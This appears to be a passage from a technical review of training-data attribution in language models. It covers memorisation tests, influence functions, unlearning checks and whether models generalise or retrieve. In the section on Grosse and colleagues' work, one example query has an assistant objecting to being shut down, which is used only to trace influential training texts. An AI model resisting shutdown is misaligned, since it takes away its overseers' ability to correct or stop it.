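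In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while retraining the smallest OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74% of the selected passages, though its training data contained no exact copies of them. A larger corpus may simply contain more near-duplicates.

Liu and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took texts too recent for a model to have trained on, created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and fine-tuned the model on the copies. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned to complete the original text, roughly 250 tokens long, word for word. An exact-match tool such as OLMoTrace would find only fragments of the original in that data, even though the model learned the text from it.

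### Memorised or merely predictable

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) rejects the conclusion that reproduction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. The paper counts near-duplicates as the same text, so a model that trained on one can have memorised the other. It argues that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text that the model cannot have trained on.

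OLMo 2 32B was tested on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given 50 tokens, the model continued 7.5% of the older passages correctly for 10 tokens. It did the same for about 1.8% of the newer passages, so nearly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the second figure was text that had been in the training data.

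Instead of counting exact matches, the comparison can also use the probability of a passage. With $N$ unseen passages, a candidate's p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of unseen passages at least as probable}}{N+1}$$

If 4 of 5,000 unseen passages are at least as probable as the candidate, $\hat p$ is about 0.001. The unseen passages must resemble the candidate in source, format and length, or the comparison is weak evidence of memorisation.

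Such a comparison can reveal memorisation that no user would encounter. Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and from a later book by the same author. The highest probability for any 50-token passage of the later book was about $10^{-21}$, an average of 0.38 per token. Passages above this level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model could be expected to generate only 12.3% of the book within 100,000 attempts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the comparison and the model can reproduce it in a realistic number of attempts.

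### Saying that an output was copied from a document

Suppose a Pythia model outputs a paragraph that also appears on one page in the Pile. A researcher needs evidence for several separate claims before saying that the model copied it from that page.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The output has the page's wording | Text search |
| The model trained on the page before writing the output | The record of training batches |
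| The wording is too probable for text the model never trained on | Comparison with similar unseen text |
| The page made the wording more probable | Retraining without the page, or an influence score as an estimate |
| Other versions of the paragraph were not enough | Retraining with those versions but without the page |

Text search, which should include near-duplicates, can establish the first claim. It can sometimes also distinguish between possible sources. If the output repeats a misprint that occurs on only one page, that page is a much more likely source than the corrected versions.

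Influence scores can find candidates that a text search would miss, because two texts can have similar gradients without sharing a long run of words. Several versions of the same paragraph near the top of a ranking suggest that the model learned from all of them. A low score doesn't rule out a page as a source, since the training data may contain other copies or the model may have learned the paragraph very well.

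Only retraining directly tests whether the model needed the page. Under a definition by Pappu and colleagues, described by Xiong and colleagues, a text is memorised if a model trained on it roughly reproduces it and a model trained without it doesn't. If the model still produces the paragraph when retrained without the page, but not when retrained without any version of it, the researcher can say that the model copied the paragraph from that group of pages. If the copies are identical, no experiment on the finished model can single out one as the source.

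Retraining without the whole group is practical for Pythia-70M, but that model can reproduce only a fifth of the sequences on the 12-billion-parameter model's list. Testing most of the passages that the largest model repeats would require retraining a model larger than Pythia-70M, which takes far more computation.

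## What attribution shows about generalisation

A model generalises when it handles cases that its training data did not contain, such as a sum it has never encountered. Researchers have used influence scores to argue that language models do this. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. If a model retrieved an answer from memory, a few training texts containing that answer would account for most of the influence on it.
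2. The influence on many answers instead comes from a large number of texts that share a method or theme with the answer but do not contain it.
3. The model has therefore learned something general from those texts.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) argues that if a model spliced its responses together from training sequences, the texts that most influenced a response should express nearly the same thoughts as the response. If they instead matched it on an abstract theme, that would suggest the model had learned higher-level concepts.

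### Abstract matches in larger models

That article summarises *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 paper in which Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. For most queries, they searched at least 10 million pretraining sequences.

In one query, an assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences shared short strings with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest model, they included a scene from a novel about a spaceship's lonely computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers also translated the query into Korean and Turkish. The ten English sequences that most influenced the original influenced the translations more strongly in larger models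 than in smaller ones.

Influence was concentrated in a small share of the sequences, but no single sequence had much. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences supplied between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 would mean that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the response's probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries whose distributions the paper plots, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these responses from many examples.

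Word order limited how abstractly the models generalised. A training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. With the order reversed, the influence fell to almost zero. This pattern suggests that training on "Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso" would do little to help a model complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is". A model that had learned the fact independently of its wording should benefit from both orders.

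Grosse and colleagues left out sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, so the lists of top sequences probably look more coherent than the raw rankings. They did not know whether the omitted sequences had real influence or reflected errors in the method. Many of the responses came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, so the scores describe how pretraining made a response possible, not why the assistant gave it.

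### Facts and calculations in two Cohere models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the argument by comparing factual questions with calculations. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, 2.5 billion tokens in total, from across pretraining and scored them with EK-FAC.

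Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 calculations. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. Ruis and colleagues chose types of calculation that the models got right at least 80% of the time. They used the whole response, including the working, as the query. To compare responses of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the model's total loss on the response.

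| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Calculations with the answer in the top 500 documents | 2 questions | none |
| Slope questions with the method in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For calculations, the highly ranked documents showed how to find a slope in code or with a formula, or contained worked examples of similar sums with other numbers. The answers were not simply missing from the sample, since the team found steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in lower-ranked documents, though a complete answer for only one.

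A document that influenced one calculation also tended to influence others of the same type. This correlation was strong in three of the four combinations of model and task, and strongest for slope calculations in the larger model. Most pairs of factual questions showed no correlation. To rule out similar wording as the cause, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the calculations but required no reasoning. These questions mostly showed no correlation either, although the format of the working seemed to explain part of the correlation between calculations.

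Individual documents had less influence on the models' calculations than on their factual answers, relative to the loss on the response. The total influence also varied less across calculations than across factual answers, which suggests that the models relied on more widely available material for calculations.

### Does retrieval concentrate influence?

In the larger model in the same study, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the positive influence for calculations than for facts. This is a reason to doubt that retrieval concentrates influence in a few texts, since the share should then have been greater for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the result could be noise, because the top document for the calculation with the most concentrated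 influence was unrelated to the question.

When a model reproduces a passage that it memorised from many copies in its training data, each copy may have almost no influence on the output. Influence spread across many texts is therefore compatible with pure retrieval. For judging whether the model is generalising, the content of the influential texts is better evidence than their number.

The calculations did not depend on an especially wide range of texts either. For the 35-billion-parameter model, documents giving the slope method appeared 51 times in the top-100 lists for the 20 slope questions, but there were only eight different documents, each appearing in about six lists on average. The best evidence for a general method is that the same texts influenced the answers to many questions, which can happen with few texts or many.

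### Pythia's answers and phrase counts in the Pile

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, approached the question through word counts. They collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted how often each pair occurred in the same document of the Pile. The counts give a simple prediction of the answer phrase $b$ from the question phrase $a$:

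$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{documents containing both } a \text{ and } b}{\text{occurrences of } a}$$

If "Burkina Faso" occurred 1,000 times and 300 documents contained both it and "Ouagadougou", the prediction would be 0.3. Wang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between these predictions and the probabilities that Pythia models gave to the correct answers. They call a high correlation distributional memorisation and treat a low one as generalisation.

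| Task | Correlation with phrase counts | Trend in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU subjects based on knowledge | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU subjects based on reasoning | Weaker for three-word phrases | Falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | Models write more phrase pairs that are absent from the Pile |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | Model and counts rank answers more differently |

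The balance therefore seems to depend on the task. Larger Pythia models improved on all four tests, but their answers followed the phrase counts more closely only on trivia.

A low correlation is weak evidence of generalisation, because a model that has learned nothing useful would also have one. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little successful reasoning to explain. A model that had memorised every fact perfectly would also have a low correlation, since it would give rare and common facts equally high probabilities. This could explain part of the decline on MMLU.

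Wang and colleagues also estimated the influence of 50 documents per question by summing dot products of gradients over several checkpoints, much as TracIn does. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair had more influence than those with only the answer phrase. In the largest model, average influence was highest for trivia. These results agree with the phrase counts, but the check covered only documents chosen by their wording, so it could not reveal texts that taught a method in other words.

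In another test, a language model rewrote the instructions given before each question to make them more or less like text in the Pile. Pythia-12B answered 28.7% of the trivia questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 23.2% with the less familiar wording. On GSM8K, the less familiar wording did slightly better, at 2.8% compared with 2.7%. The instructions differed in more than their familiarity, so these results are weak evidence about where the answers came from.

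### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), mentioned above in connection with sampling, studies 576 document categories. Each category combines one of 24 topics, such as literature, with one of 24 formats, such as a question-and-answer forum. The study used TrackStar to score up to 10,000 documents per category for their influence on Olmo 3 7B, then averaged the scores within each category.

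The study used four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings and motives in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks science questions that require reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of the social sciences and the other testing knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

Matlin and colleagues report that, across the 576 categories, scores for SocialIQA, the social reasoning test, correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer forums helped with SocialIQA, while technical documentation helped most with the other tests. The positive influence on SocialIQA was spread more evenly over the categories, as expected if the argument for generalisation is correct.

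To check the scores, the team made the model "unlearn" documents by training an adapter to predict them worse while still predicting other documents well. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the 200 most influential documents with unlearning random ones. The paper describes the two sets as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the project's data page, puts the number of random documents at 1,000. The last column below is the median over 24 topics and three seeds.

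| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning influential documents (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points (1.30 to 2.20) |
| MMLU, STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points (−0.03 to 0.55) |
| MMLU, social sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points (−0.18 to 0.42) |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points (−0.43 to −0.09) |

The check clearly supports the scores only for SocialIQA. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. In a separate experiment with 2,000 documents per topic, unlearning random documents from the whole corpus often did about as much damage as unlearning documents from one topic. According to the paper's revised abstract, the selective effect of unlearning also appeared in two other open models, but the helpful categories differed.

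Unlearning is also a poor substitute for training without the documents. The team stopped once the model predicted the documents no better than the original model predicted shuffled versions of them, but a model that had never trained on a document would still predict it far better than shuffled words. The unlearning test, like the tail-patch test, favours gradient methods. TrackStar gives a high score to documents whose gradients align with the benchmark's, so reversing training on those documents should harm the benchmark even if the model learned the skill elsewhere.

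### Noise, shared format and common answers

Estimation errors alone can make influence look widely spread. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argue that changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behaviour.

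Suppose that only ten of 5 million documents influence an answer, each with a true score of 1,000, and that every estimated score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The positive errors would add up to about 2 million. The ten real sources would still top the ranking, but they would supply only 0.5% of the total positive score.

If the scores were only normally distributed noise, the top 1% of sequences would hold about 7% of the positive influence. Grosse and colleagues found at least 12%, so their scores were more concentrated than that. But errors can also be concentrated, for instance in texts with very large gradients. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a total based only on positive scores would be distorted if positive and negative influences largely cancel out.

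Independent errors cannot explain why documents had similar influence on different slope questions. A shared format could, because of how the scores work. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the gradients of two queries after multiplication by the inverse Hessian, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the document gradients. The correlation between the two queries' scores is

$$\frac{v_1^{\top}\Sigma\,v_2}{\sqrt{(v_1^{\top}\Sigma\,v_1)(v_2^{\top}\Sigma\,v_2)}}$$

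The correlation is high if the two questions have similar gradients. Computing it over similar documents that the model had never trained on would give almost the same value. The correlation therefore shows that the model handles the two questions in similar ways, which supports the idea of a shared procedure, but it doesn't show which documents taught that procedure. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole correlation, given the results for the questions that needed no reasoning. A stronger test would use the same calculation in very different formats, such as a formula, a word problem and a program.

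A very common answer, such as 7 − 4 = 3, probably appears many times in the training data and is easy to predict, so the documents containing it could rank low in influence even if the model had memorised it. Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing such steps rank low, but this is weaker evidence against retrieval for simple arithmetic than it would be for a long and unusual calculation.

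### Rare sources and misleading averages

A sample can also miss a rare document that had a large effect. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models could have relied on sources too rare to appear among the 5 million documents they sampled. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant, documents had similar influence on similar calculations, and a model hardly needs rare texts to learn to subtract and multiply small numbers. This reasoning is convincing for simple arithmetic, but it would be less convincing for an unusual problem whose full solution appeared on only a few web pages.

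The risk is greater when influence has a heavy tail. For three of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the distribution that best fitted the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation. For such queries, a larger search could find scores much higher than any found so far.

Averaging scores over a category reduces noise but can hide opposite effects, as it did for the blocks of arithmetic in *MathaMAGICal*. This could also happen with code, which Ruis and colleagues found over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for calculations. Reporting the spread of scores within each category, or the shares of very helpful and very harmful documents, would reveal such cases without further gradient calculations.

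Matlin and colleagues also averaged the gradients of the 10,000 SocialIQA queries into a single gradient before scoring the documents. If the model drew on fiction for some questions and advice forums for others, the combined profile would look broad even though each question had a narrow set of sources. Scoring smaller groups of similar questions separately would test this.

Equal sampling also hides differences in category size. The category with the highest average influence on SocialIQA combines literature with customer support, and its score was 16 standard deviations above the average category. It contains only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion categorised documents, compared with 10.7 million for literature in the form of creative writing. A high average means that a typical document in the category is helpful, but the category may still have taught the model little of what it knows.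 Even a low error rate in the automatic sorting could also put many misplaced documents in such a small category. Ai2 cautions against treating the results as a recipe, such as adding more literature to improve social reasoning.

### What retraining would add

Researchers can test generalisation without influence scores by removing every example of a certain kind, retraining the model and checking whether it still handles that kind. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in their grammar experiments, and their model still chose the right quantifier in most cases.

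*MathaMAGICal* provides similar evidence for arithmetic, because its model failed on a new order of operations once the team removed the worked examples. The skill therefore depended on texts that used the same method or format as the test problems but did not contain their answers.

The same approach could distinguish retrieval from a learned method in the calculations that Ruis and colleagues studied. The researcher would train one small model without any text containing the steps of chosen sums, another without texts that work through the same procedure on different numbers, and a third without an equal number of random texts. If the first model failed only on the chosen sums, it must have depended on memorised steps. If it still solved them while the second failed on both old and new sums, it must have learned a general method from the texts that demonstrate the procedure. A further run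 should also change the format of the worked examples, since a model may fail because it hasn't learned the format, even if it has learned the arithmetic.

Retraining would also help explain failed predictions. As Matlin and colleagues point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a prediction can fail because the influence estimates are wrong or because the explanation drawn from them is wrong. On a small model, a researcher can check the estimates by removing the highest-scoring texts and retraining. If this has the predicted effect, but retraining without other texts that have the supposedly important property does not, the scores were useful and the explanation was mistaken.

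The study of Olmo 3 took about 37,000 H200 processor-hours, including 20,000 for the gradients of the sampled documents. The same time would be enough to train Pythia-410M about 70 times, at the processing speed assumed in the estimates above. A model this small would do poorly on many of the tests, but its loss on the correct answers could still show which categories matter. One training run could leave out all the customer-support texts about literature, which would hardly change the size of the corpus. If the loss on SocialIQA rose no more than after removing the same number of random documents, the category's high score would show only that more text of this kind might help, not that the model had learned its social reasoning from it.
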